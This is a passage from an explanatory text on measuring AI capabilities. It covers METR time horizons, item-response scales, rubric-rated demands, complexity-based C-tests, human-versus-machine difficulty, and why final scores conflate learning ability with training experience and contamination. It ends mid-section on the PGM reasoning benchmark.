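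The horizon is an ability, which METR measures on a scale of difficulty based on how many hours tasks take people. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The link with IRT is exact. METR (2026) gives this formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

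Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the agent's curve. Solving for p gives the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) = 1/(1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

This is the two-parameter model with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the steepness β belongs to the agent rather than the item. β therefore plays much the same role as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's generality. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours reaches 80% success on 30-minute tasks if β is 1, but only on tasks of seven and a half minutes if β is 0.5.

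METR fits each agent's curve separately, so a newly released model cannot change the horizon of an old one. A task also has a difficulty before any AI system attempts it. Measuring difficulty by human completion time therefore partly avoids the circularity objection, but only by making human professionals the reference population.

How long people take on a task depends on who they are and what they know. METR's workers lack the background that an employee on the same project would have, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets, reports no human pass rate. It explains that such a rate would depend on the workers' experience, the time they get and whether anyone reviews their work, and that there is no standard choice for any of these. Working times have the same problem.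 Averaging only the successful times adds another, because a task that every expert finishes in two hours gets the same length as one that most experts fail and the rest finish in two hours.

Human time also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded in every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If human time captured all of the difficulty, GPT-5 would have succeeded in about half of its attempts at each of these tasks.

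Equal multiples of human time are also not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of these tasks. It used IRT to estimate how hard each task was for the systems, and a flexible curve to relate that difficulty to human time. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. An agent therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to extend its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

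The choice of tasks also affects the apparent pace of progress. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January but kept the same method, the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed from 196 days.

The latest models have reached the end of the scale, so measurements in hours now show the same ceiling effect as percentage scores. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities.

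METR's November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than earlier ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

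METR had already cautioned that nearly all of its earlier tasks came from software, machine learning and cybersecurity and had answers a computer could check. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A horizon measured on software therefore cannot be used for other kinds of work, and any horizon in hours needs to be reported with the kind of work it covers.

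### Demands rated from the content of an item

Zhou and colleagues avoid both populations by rating what an item requires. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves, which can make it harder without requiring more of any skill. They separately rate how hard the answer is to guess, from 0 to 100.

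In the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look, the subject has to understand that she has a false belief about where the marble is. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the test might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B, some B are C" might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.

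The rubric for the amount of work, which Zhou and colleagues call "volume", follows the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. METR's difficulty scale is therefore close to just one of the 18 rubrics. Zhou and colleagues treat volume as extraneous because ten simple sums take longer than one but don't require more skill at arithmetic. METR tries to avoid tasks that bundle many small problems together, and counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

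Rating thousands of items by hand would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on levels after discussing their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those levels. The model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

A system's ability on one scale comes from its results at each level. To measure how well Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, performs at level 3 in natural science, Zhou and colleagues use only questions rated 3 for natural science and no higher than 3 for anything else. Otherwise, the model might fail a question because of difficult algebra rather than the natural science. They repeat this for the other levels, fit a curve to the success rates, and define the model's ability as the level where the curve crosses 50%, which is 4.3. The model should therefore correctly answer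 somewhat more than half of the level 4 questions and somewhat less than half of those at level 5.

Llama's accuracy on all the questions used for this curve was 62%. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3. Other models' results do not affect Llama's ability value either.

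An ability profile consists of eighteen such numbers. Across 15 language models, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logical and quantitative reasoning. A profile can also explain particular failures. A system with an ability of 2 in some area will probably fail an item that demands 4, however strong its other abilities are.

For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each language model, using the items' ratings and that model's earlier results. The average AUROC was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on benchmarks left out of the training entirely. The fine-tuned Llama predictor did equally well on familiar tasks, but it took 300 hours to train, while the predictors based on ratings took four seconds. On new tasks, the predictors based on ratings did better, 0.81 to 0.79,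 and on new benchmarks the predictors based on wording got much worse. This is good evidence that the ratings describe something general about difficulty. It is less direct evidence for the ability values, because the predictors learned their own way of using the ratings and did not simply compare abilities with demands.

The ability values are least certain for the strongest systems. Even at level 5, the best models had success rates well above zero, so the results did not show the level at which those rates would approach zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore added an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half of the total weight in the fit, so an ability above 5 partly reflects that choice. They describe their scales as absolute, and adding new models does leave the scales unchanged, but people decided what the levels mean and a language model applied them.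 An item can also be hard for a reason that no rubric covers.

These ratings let testers choose items before any system has answered them. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the scales to pick small subsets of items that are cheaper to run than a whole benchmark.

Burden and colleagues had earlier connected demands and abilities with a *measurement layout*, a network of equations that specifies which abilities an item draws on and how they combine. Their main example is the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents look for rewards in a simulated three-dimensional arena. Here the demands are physical facts, such as a reward's size and distance. Smaller rewards are harder to see, and more distant ones are harder to reach.

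The layout calculates a separate chance of success for each of the two abilities. It subtracts the reward's distance and position from the agent's navigation ability and turns the result into a probability with the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model. It does the same for sight. It then multiplies the two probabilities, because good navigation is useless to an agent that cannot see the reward. An agent with an 80% chance of navigating successfully and a 50% chance of seeing the reward would succeed about 40% of the time. A sum would be more suitable if strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other. The layout also allows for an agent's preference for turning left or right, and for unexplained noise.

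Burden and colleagues can then infer an agent's abilities from its successes and failures. If an agent fails to find a reward hidden behind a wall, the cause could be poor navigation, poor memory or a failure to grasp that hidden objects still exist. If the agent does well on other tasks that demand navigation and memory, the last explanation becomes the most likely. The researchers applied the simpler layout, for sight and navigation, to 68 competitors on 69 tasks, and found agents in the middle of the field whose two abilities differed noticeably. They could tell little more about the best and worst agents than that they were at the top or bottom, because the range of task difficulty was too narrow.

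Layouts account better for how abilities combine than Zhou and colleagues' curves, which deal with one demand at a time. However, someone has to identify the demands and write suitable equations for every new kind of task. This is feasible for an arena with a few measurable features, but general rubrics are much easier to apply to thousands of questions about law, chemistry and history.

### The complexity of the solution

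A more mathematical approach derives difficulty from the rule that a subject must discover. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) finds this approach attractive because testers can generate exercises from first principles and be sure what they are measuring. The main example is the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. The subject has to continue letter series like those in intelligence tests.

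The basic idea is that a simple pattern has a short description. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a series is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general method can find that program with certainty, and a short program might take an enormously long time to run. Leonid Levin's version, written Kt, therefore adds the logarithm of the running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length + log₂ running time), among all programs that produce x

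Kt is directly related to the work of solving the item. A solver with no other clues could try programs systematically, giving more time to shorter ones. If the right program is 10 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps, the search takes at most about 2^10 × 1,024 steps, or roughly a million. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 20, which is also Kt. Each extra bit doubles the limit.

An item also needs a clear answer, and many series in ordinary tests do not have one. In the series a, b, b, c, c, the next letter is c if the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times. It is d if the rule is to write a once and every other letter twice. The two rules are about equally simple, so the C-test excludes the series. It includes a series only if all the simplest rules that fit the visible letters give the same next letter, a condition called *unquestionability*.

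The programs in the original C-test came from running through the possibilities in a very basic programming language. That language contains no knowledge of the world, so a rule that people find obvious, such as "the kings and queens of England", would need an extremely long program. An item's measured complexity therefore depends on the programming language the tester uses.

Hernández-Orallo's new version, C-test ONE, makes use of this dependence by replacing the programming language with a language model. Programs are now descriptions in ordinary English, and the more probable a description is under the model, the fewer bits it takes. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. For a series made of the initials of the chemical elements (H, H, L, B, B, C and so on), the hint "chemical elements" may be enough for the model to continue it. The item's difficulty is the number of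 bits in the most probable such hint, given the visible part of the series, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model needs to work out the answer.

A small model can create items that much stronger models cannot solve, because checking a rule is easier than discovering it. The language model Gemini 3.6 Flash invented 151 rules and looked for rival rules that fit the same terms. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, then had to produce the right continuation when given a hint. After these checks, 51 items remained. Twelve models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, attempted each item three times without hints.

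Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Running time contributed very little to this, since the hint component of difficulty alone gave −0.78. A measure of how unusual the visible series is under Qwen3-14B, which requires no knowledge of the rule, gave −0.68. Complexity therefore predicts difficulty well, but on 51 items its advantage over this much cruder measure is modest.

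The strongest subject, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below a one-third chance of success at about 190 bits, while the hardest item was at 380. Only a few items are above 190 bits, but they have difficulty values and known answers even though current models mostly fail them. The other three sources are more limited for items this hard, because a population's results can't determine the difficulty of an item that every system fails, METR needs people who can finish the task, and the rubrics score everything very demanding as 5+.

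The difficulty values depend on the model used to measure the hints. The smaller Qwen3-8B could confirm only 32 items and generally gave the same items higher difficulties than Qwen3-14B did, because many hints that helped the larger model did not help it. The search for rival rules may also miss one, in which case some answers marked wrong on the hardest items could be reasonable. So far the test contains only series, in English and mostly drawn from Western culture, so an ability of 190 bits does not directly measure how well a system writes software or understands other minds.

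### Can people and machines share a scale?

A shared scale requires the differences in difficulty between items to be about the same for people and AI systems. An item that is 1 unit harder than another for people should also be about 1 unit harder for AI systems, even if one group does better overall. Dhar and colleagues tested the same condition with translated questions, comparing languages instead of people and AI systems.

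Percentages can mislead here. *FlowBench*, a test of spatial reasoning, asks people and AI models about the positions of objects in a scene. Some questions are about relations, such as which of two objects is closer to a third, and others involve a threshold, such as how many objects lie within a given distance. *FlowBench* (2026) reports that people struggle with threshold questions and that the best models lose less accuracy on them than people do. The last column of this table gives the drop in accuracy in the logarithmic units of the Rasch model.

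| | Relations | Thresholds | Drop in points | Drop in Rasch units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.2% | 71.3% | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.2% | 85.6% | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89.5% | 80.6% | 8.9 | 0.7 |

On this scale, the extra difficulty of thresholds is the same for GPT-6 Astra as for people. Astra loses fewer percentage points only because it starts closer to 100%. The conversion is rough because it uses averages over many questions and because people and models answered different subsets. But the figures fit a shared scale quite well, at least for Astra, and they are not evidence that machines have a special strength in judging distances.

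Other results in *FlowBench* fit less well. Astra beat people in every category of the "Real" questions, whereas people beat all the base models on the "Sim" questions. People's characteristic mistake on questions involving movement was to answer as if nothing had moved. They got 84% right when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% when it changed the answer. When the movement changed the answer to a question about which objects are in front, every wrong answer people gave was the one that had been correct before the movement.

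The clearest disagreements come from tasks that people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 such prompts, grouped into families of four closely related versions. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all four versions.

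Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts to produce this contrast. Each original prompt qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and reviewers found the failure absurd. The exam therefore proves that such items exist, but not how common they are among everyday tasks. Its high single-try scores mean most items are easy for the best models too.

Even so, the remaining errors are hard to explain with a single scale. In the Rasch model, a success rate of 97% places a subject only about 3.5 units above an item. On a single scale, models that can help with research mathematics should be much further above a task like counting mugs, and should almost never fail it. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helps far less with it than with text and symbols. Seeing and reasoning therefore need separate scales, as in the ability profiles,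 although Zhou and colleagues' rubrics do not yet cover images.

Within one kind of work, testers can sometimes convert human difficulty into machine difficulty without assuming that they are the same. Fithian's curve does this for software tasks. Where the curve is flat, the time a task takes humans no longer indicates how hard it is for AI. The curve describes the average task, so an individual two-hour task may still be trivial for a model or too hard for it. The curve may also shift as developers train new systems on tasks of certain lengths, and testers will then have to estimate it again.

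## Why a final score does not reveal learning ability

The difficulty scales described so far measure what a subject can do on the day of the test. How much practice it needed to get there makes no difference to the result. Yang and Kunda's claim about final scores rests on this gap, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. Learning ability relates experience to skill, for given priors.
2. A final score is evidence of skill at one moment.
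3. AI systems differ widely in their experience and priors, and their developers often disclose neither.
4. The same final score is therefore compatible with very different learning abilities.

If the premises are true, it follows that a final score does not reveal learning ability. How much this matters depends on how much AI systems differ, and on whether human scores reveal learning ability any better.

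### Two learners

Suppose each training example removes the same small fraction of a learner's remaining errors. Its skill, as a share of perfect performance, is then

skill = 1 − e^(−n/τ)

where n is the number of training examples and τ (tau) is the number the learner needs to reach 63%. A fast learner has a small τ. The table compares a learner with a τ of 1,000 and one with a τ of 10,000.

| Training examples | Fast learner | Slow learner |
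|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 2,500 | 92% | 22% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

One of the two learners learns ten times as fast as the other, but after 50,000 examples each, their scores are so close that a test of ordinary length could hardly distinguish them. If the fast learner gets only 1,000 examples and the slow one gets 50,000, the slow learner scores 99% and the fast one 63%.

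Item response theory does not correct for this. If every item has a difficulty of 0, these scores correspond to abilities of 5.0 and 0.5, so the slow learner is rated 4.5 units more able, which is correct as a measure of current performance.

A tester can also work backwards from a score to τ. For a learner that scores 80%, the formula gives τ = n/1.61. That is about 620 if the learner saw 1,000 examples and about 62,000 if it saw 100,000. If the tester knows the amount of experience only to within a factor of 100, the estimated speed of learning has the same uncertainty.

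Even when n is known exactly, a final score does not reveal learning ability if the learners start from different priors. Suppose a slow learner begins with built-in knowledge equivalent to 9,000 examples. After 1,000 real examples it reaches 63%, the same as a fast learner that began with nothing. But the slow learner started at 59%, so it gained only 4 points from the same training.

A final score can still give some evidence of learning ability if the tester knows limits on the system's experience. If a system without a head start scores 80% and cannot have seen more than 1,000 examples, its τ is at most about 620. If another scores only 10% after at least 50,000 examples, its τ is at least about 475,000. A high score is hard to interpret when the amount of training is unknown and possibly enormous, as it is for many commercial language models.

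Real learning curves are less regular than this formula, but the argument holds as long as skill grows with experience and some learners need more experience than others to reach the same level.

### A program that beat the average IQ

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI developers to have their systems take IQ tests, and doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a program by Sanghi and Dowe had already taken such tests in 2003. The program had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

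The program could handle two kinds of question. In one, it had to supply a missing number or letter in a series such as 7, 10, 13, 16. It checked whether the series fitted one of several stock patterns, including constant steps, constant ratios, squares, cubes and Fibonacci numbers. In the other, it used the word list to find a beginning or ending that would complete several words. For every other kind of question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for random guessing. It still scored above the human average of 100 on some of the tests.

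The program's rules came from its programmers, who had noticed that most IQ questions belong to a few types. The program had not learned the rules from examples, so its score was evidence of the programmers' learning, not its own. It also scored slightly higher overall than people on the C-test, where each item's difficulty is calculated from the complexity of its rule. These precise difficulty values showed how complex a series the program could continue, but not how it had acquired that skill.

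This program was clearly not a general intelligence, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that psychologists could easily assemble IQ tests it would fail. But they argue that such tests would work like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The tests would separate people from current machines, and testers would have to replace them as machines improved. Choosing questions because current machines fail them would not make the tests better measures of intelligence.

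They also explain why inferring ability from a score is safer for people than for machines. Human test-takers belong to a population whose members have much in common, and the tests are designed on the assumption that they do. Machines don't form such a population, because a programmer can make a computer behave in any way it is capable of, including failing the easy items and passing the hard ones.

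### Two hours of practice against 924

The Sanghi and Dowe program is an extreme case because it did no learning. The Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo while avoiding hazards, allows a comparison between two players that both learned. In 2015 DeepMind published results comparing its Deep Q-Network (DQN), a system that learned to play 49 Atari games, with a professional game tester. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) reports their practice times alongside their scores. The professional had practised each game for about two hours and the DQN for about 924 hours, roughly 460 times as long.

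Even with its practice, the original DQN scored below 10% of the human level at *Frostbite*. This low score is informative because DQN would not count as a fast learner under any reasonable estimate of how much it practiced. Improved versions eventually reached 96% of the human level, according to the NYU Center for Data Science, and that figure alone would suggest that the machine and the professional were nearly equal.

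Lake and colleagues also give results for an improved version after less practice. It reached 46% of the human level after 231 hours and 19% after 116 hours. After two hours, as much practice as the professional had, it scored below 3.5%. Random play scores about 1.5%.

These figures come from systems from a decade ago and do not show how much of the difference was due to learning ability. The professional had probably played some of the games before, and had a lifetime's experience of watching objects move and avoiding danger. The DQN began with very little knowledge of any kind. In the terms of the worked example, the professional may have learned faster, had a larger head start, or both.

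*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which describes the simulated arena used in the Animal-AI Olympics, raises the same difficulty for comparisons between machines. Competitors there choose their own training exercises. If two teams use different learning algorithms and different exercises, the results compare each team's combination of algorithm and exercises rather than the algorithms alone. Psychologists who study animals have long faced this problem. Before they interpret a success, they consider the animal's evolutionary history, earlier training and familiarity with the apparatus.

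### Training on the test task

For language models, differences in experience are harder to see than in *Frostbite*, where researchers could count the hours. Two developers may use the same amount of text, but one may include far more material that resembles the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much this can affect comparisons. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the test when preparing a model, such as adding question-and-answer exercises to its training text or choosing the mix of text by its effect on benchmark scores. They do not regard this as cheating, because the model need not see any test questions.

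Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Base models have completed their general training on text but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers divided them into older and newer models at November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

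The researchers then trained all the models on the same material before testing them, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K. The gaps shrank to about half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models improved a great deal, some from the level of random guessing, while the newer models gained little.

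In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately reproduced the gap using only older models. Copies that had received the extra preparation scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, much like the newer models. The lead disappeared after both groups received further preparation.

The researchers also checked whether the newer models had memorised test questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, are usually scored by which of four possible answers a model finds most probable as a continuation of the question. Newer and older models did equally well under this method. When the researchers instead listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. Memorised answers should have helped under both methods, so the newer models' advantage lay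 mainly in handling the multiple-choice format. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to the probability method cut their lead from 7 points to less than one.

Rankings of developers changed too. Before the common preparation, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and the older Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, models from all three families scored nearly the same for a given amount of computation.

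This does not show that all the models learn equally well from text. The comparison holds training computation constant, and that is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A small model trained on a lot of text can therefore use as much computation as a large one trained on much less. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, with similar computation. Since Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters, it must have been trained on several times as much text.

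Giving every model the same preparation might also have hidden real differences by bringing them all to the same plateau, as happens to the two learners after 50,000 examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores after the preparation still rose steadily with computation. The results are strong evidence for the narrower point that a difference in experience, which outsiders could not see, was large enough to make one generation or family of models look much better than another.

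### Contamination

Training on the test task gives a model a real skill, even if only at answering multiple-choice questions. *Contamination*, in which information about the actual test items reaches the model, can raise the score without raising the skill. If a model would solve 60% of new items but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, its expected score is 68%.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) distinguishes several ways that information about a test can leak. Training and test items may share a source, such as two questions about the same passage. A training item may also be nearly identical to a test item without matching it word for word. A search for exact matches can miss paraphrased items and training data derived from a benchmark. Information can also leak through repeated testing, even when the training data contain nothing from the test. If a developer tries fifty versions of a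 model on 100 items, and each version has an independent 50% chance of answering each item correctly, the best version will score about 61% by luck. A developer who publishes only that result overstates the model's skill by about 11 points.

Checks have become more thorough in response. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared each of 1,535 training tasks, mostly related to command-line work, with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check works only on data that researchers can inspect, so when they start with another company's model, it cannot cover that model's earlier training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it notoriously difficult to discover what a finished model was trained on, and existing methods only partly succeed.

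Even a perfectly clean test would accurately measure a system's present skill, but not how quickly the system acquired it.

### Are human scores different?

Yang and Kunda's contrast between AI systems and people has some basis. The makers of intelligence tests keep the items secret and compare children of the same age. They also choose puzzles far removed from daily life, so that previous experience matters less.

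Secrecy prevents people from memorising the answers, but they can still be coached on similar puzzles, which is the human equivalent of training on the test task. Schooling may matter too. Yang and Kunda cite research in which self-directed study and complex educational activities strengthened the ability to make sense of unfamiliar material, which Raven's puzzles test. Education improved this ability more readily than the ability to recall what one has learned.

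Average intelligence scores have also risen substantially since testing began, a change known as the *Flynn effect*. Yang and Kunda favour better food and medical care as the explanation, because scores have risen as height and birth weight have increased and infant mortality has fallen. They think television, computer games and changes in schooling fit the timing less well. If they are right, healthier children may really learn better, so the effect does not show that experience has distorted the scores. Still, the effect shows that comparing a score with the average makes sense only if the people compared grew up in similar conditions.

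Human scores therefore have the same weakness, but usually to a smaller degree. If two pupils score the same and one has had twice as many relevant lessons, the formula for the two learners gives that pupil a τ twice as large. An examiner who assumed equal schooling would be wrong by a factor of two, compared with a factor of almost 500 for someone who assumed equal practice for the DQN and the professional. Two children of the same age who both attend school can't differ that much in hours of lessons. Scores are a much less reliable guide to learning ability when people come from very different backgrounds, or when only one of two candidates has been coached.

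### Holding experience fixed

One obvious remedy for unequal experience is to give every learner the same amount. The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, does this for language models. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers chose these limits to resemble the amount of language people encounter while growing up.

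*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 32 models. The table shows average scores on the language tasks for the winner of each track and for two reference models that the organisers trained, GPT-2 and GPT-BERT. GPT-2 is a standard design from 2019. GPT-BERT, which won the previous year's challenge, learns to fill in missing words as well as to predict the next one. The table uses the version that divides its training equally between the two.

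| | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| Winning entry | 58.3 | 58.4 |

Each column compares models with the same word limit, so a higher score is some evidence of better learning. GPT-BERT beat GPT-2 by 7 to 8 points in both tracks, and it scored higher with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. Different models won the two tracks, so the last row does not show that extra data failed to help.

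Some BabyLM entries also did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a slightly altered ungrammatical one. The entries had trained on far less text than models of that kind, which typically train on trillions of words. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the entries still scored below both Llama and people.

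Experience can still differ under the same word limit, partly because entrants may choose their own texts. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) calculate in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that only about 10% of the words used by the 2024 winner were child-directed speech. The winner of the 10-million-word track in 2025 used none. Models may also read the same text repeatedly, whereas a child hears each conversation once. Early entrants could repeat texts without limit, and those that used more computation tended to score higher. The organisers therefore limited total reading in 2025 to 100 million words in the smaller track and a billion in the others, or about ten passes. That year they found no strong link between computation and score in the two tracks shown above.

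The fourth round took place in 2026, with a workshop in Budapest in October. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, kept the limits on text and repetition and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. They adjusted the track's word counts because the languages need different amounts of text to express the same content. They did not limit computation, partly because the entries are unlikely, by some estimates, to use more of it than a child's brain does.

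*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026), which ranked first in the new track when it was submitted, used a large language model to summarise the organisers' English texts and translate them into Dutch and Chinese. It also used a larger model than the reference one and had it read individual characters. These changes combined raised the score by 11 points over the reference model. The entry stayed within the word limit, but the limit did not count the far greater training of the system that prepared its text. Olmo benefited from Qwen's training in much the same way.

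In the English tracks, teams varied the design of the network. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports two entries that ranked 6th and 7th of 55 in the 100-million-word track at the time of writing. The better one beat GPT-2 on eight of nine benchmarks. In the smaller track, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model with about a tenth of GPT-2's parameters that scored 35.4 overall, compared with GPT-2's 37.4. Because teams in each track had the same word limit, these results are evidence about the designs, although the teams also trained their models differently.

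Limiting a model's training text does not control for its priors, which matter more when data are scarce. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that a model trained on a child-sized amount of text mostly reflects its built-in tendencies, including its architecture and the way it adjusts its parameters. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to compare the model's learning with a child's, but not for an engineer choosing a training procedure, because those tendencies are part of the procedure. Bazin and colleagues find that models trained on child-like text generally do not match people on tests of syntax, but limiting the number of words is not enough to tell whether the models have worse priors or make worse use of their training text.

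The size of the limit also matters. In the worked example, both learners have learned almost nothing after 10 examples. The gap between them is widest after about 2,560 examples, at 70 points, and shrinks to less than one point after 50,000. In a real example from BabyLM, Charpentier and colleagues tested models on the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed". Scores did not change over the first 10 to 50 million words of training text, then began to rise. A test during the flat period would have shown no difference between a model that was about to improve and one that never would.

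For this reason, entrants must also submit copies of their models from earlier in training, one for every million words up to 10 million and then at wider intervals. A final score under a fixed limit can show which procedure did better with that amount of text. The earlier copies show whether the procedures ranked in the same order throughout training.

### When only present skill matters

Many people who use AI have no reason to care how it learned. A company that wants to sort its incoming mail should choose the slow learner that scores 99% over the fast learner that scores 63%. Someone else supplied the 50,000 training examples, and if the mail stays the same, the system doesn't need to learn anything more. The company can choose between the two using their final scores on a fair sample of its own mail.

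Public benchmarks are rarely a sample of the work a user needs done, so the model's training matters. A user who reads an MMLU score as a measure of knowledge may choose a newer model that is mainly better at multiple-choice questions. Small changes in the task can also lower scores sharply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports agents that scored between about 280 and 300 at *Frostbite*, but around 10 or less when the ice floes were in different positions. Anyone who expects the work to change needs to know how well the system would perform afterward and how much new training it would require.

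Learning ability matters most to users who train a model further. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that developers usually adapt base models before using them, so a score from before the adaptation may be a poor guide to the result. A user who rejected the Pythia models for scoring no better than chance would have missed how much they improved after training on the right exercises. The researchers recommend giving all models the same preparation before comparing them. They liken this to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and it became something every athlete could do.

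The distinction also matters to people who follow the progress of AI without using any particular model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the best scores for each amount of computation before and after November 2023. When they gave all the models the same preparation, the improvement was about a sixth as large. Much of the apparent progress in turning computation into skill had come from preparing models for the kind of test they would take.

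## Using learning tasks as test items

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same preparation, which made part of the training part of the test. Yang and Kunda would go further and make each whole learning task a test item. The subject being tested is then a training procedure, and an item's difficulty is how hard the task is to learn, which may differ from how hard any one puzzle is to solve.

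Yang and Kunda score a learning task by overall performance because a single answer is weak evidence about a learner. People judge which of two image classifiers is better by accuracy on a whole test set, not by whether each recognises one particular photograph. Yang and Kunda also let learning tasks differ in more than their data, so the same puzzles make a different item if they are presented in another way or with extra help during training.

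### The eight learning tasks of PGM

Their main example is PGM, which Barrett, Hill and colleagues introduced in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018) to find out which kinds of generalisation neural networks can manage. Each puzzle is a Raven-style grid with eight possible answers, so guessing gets 12.5% right on average. One to four rules govern each grid, and each rule combines a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. The rule "progression, shape, colour", for example, means that the shapes get progressively darker or lighter along the rows or columns. There are 29 usable combinations.

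PGM has eight versions, which Barrett and colleagues call generalisation regimes. Each has 1.2 million training puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. In the neutral version, both sets follow the same rules, and in the other seven the test puzzles contain something the training puzzles lack.

The table gives the test accuracy of four networks. WReN, which compares the panels of a puzzle in pairs, was the best network that Barrett and colleagues tried. The other results come from *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025), which introduces PoNG and repeats other networks' figures from earlier papers. One of those networks, the Slot Abstractor from *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024), separates each picture into objects and then compares them.

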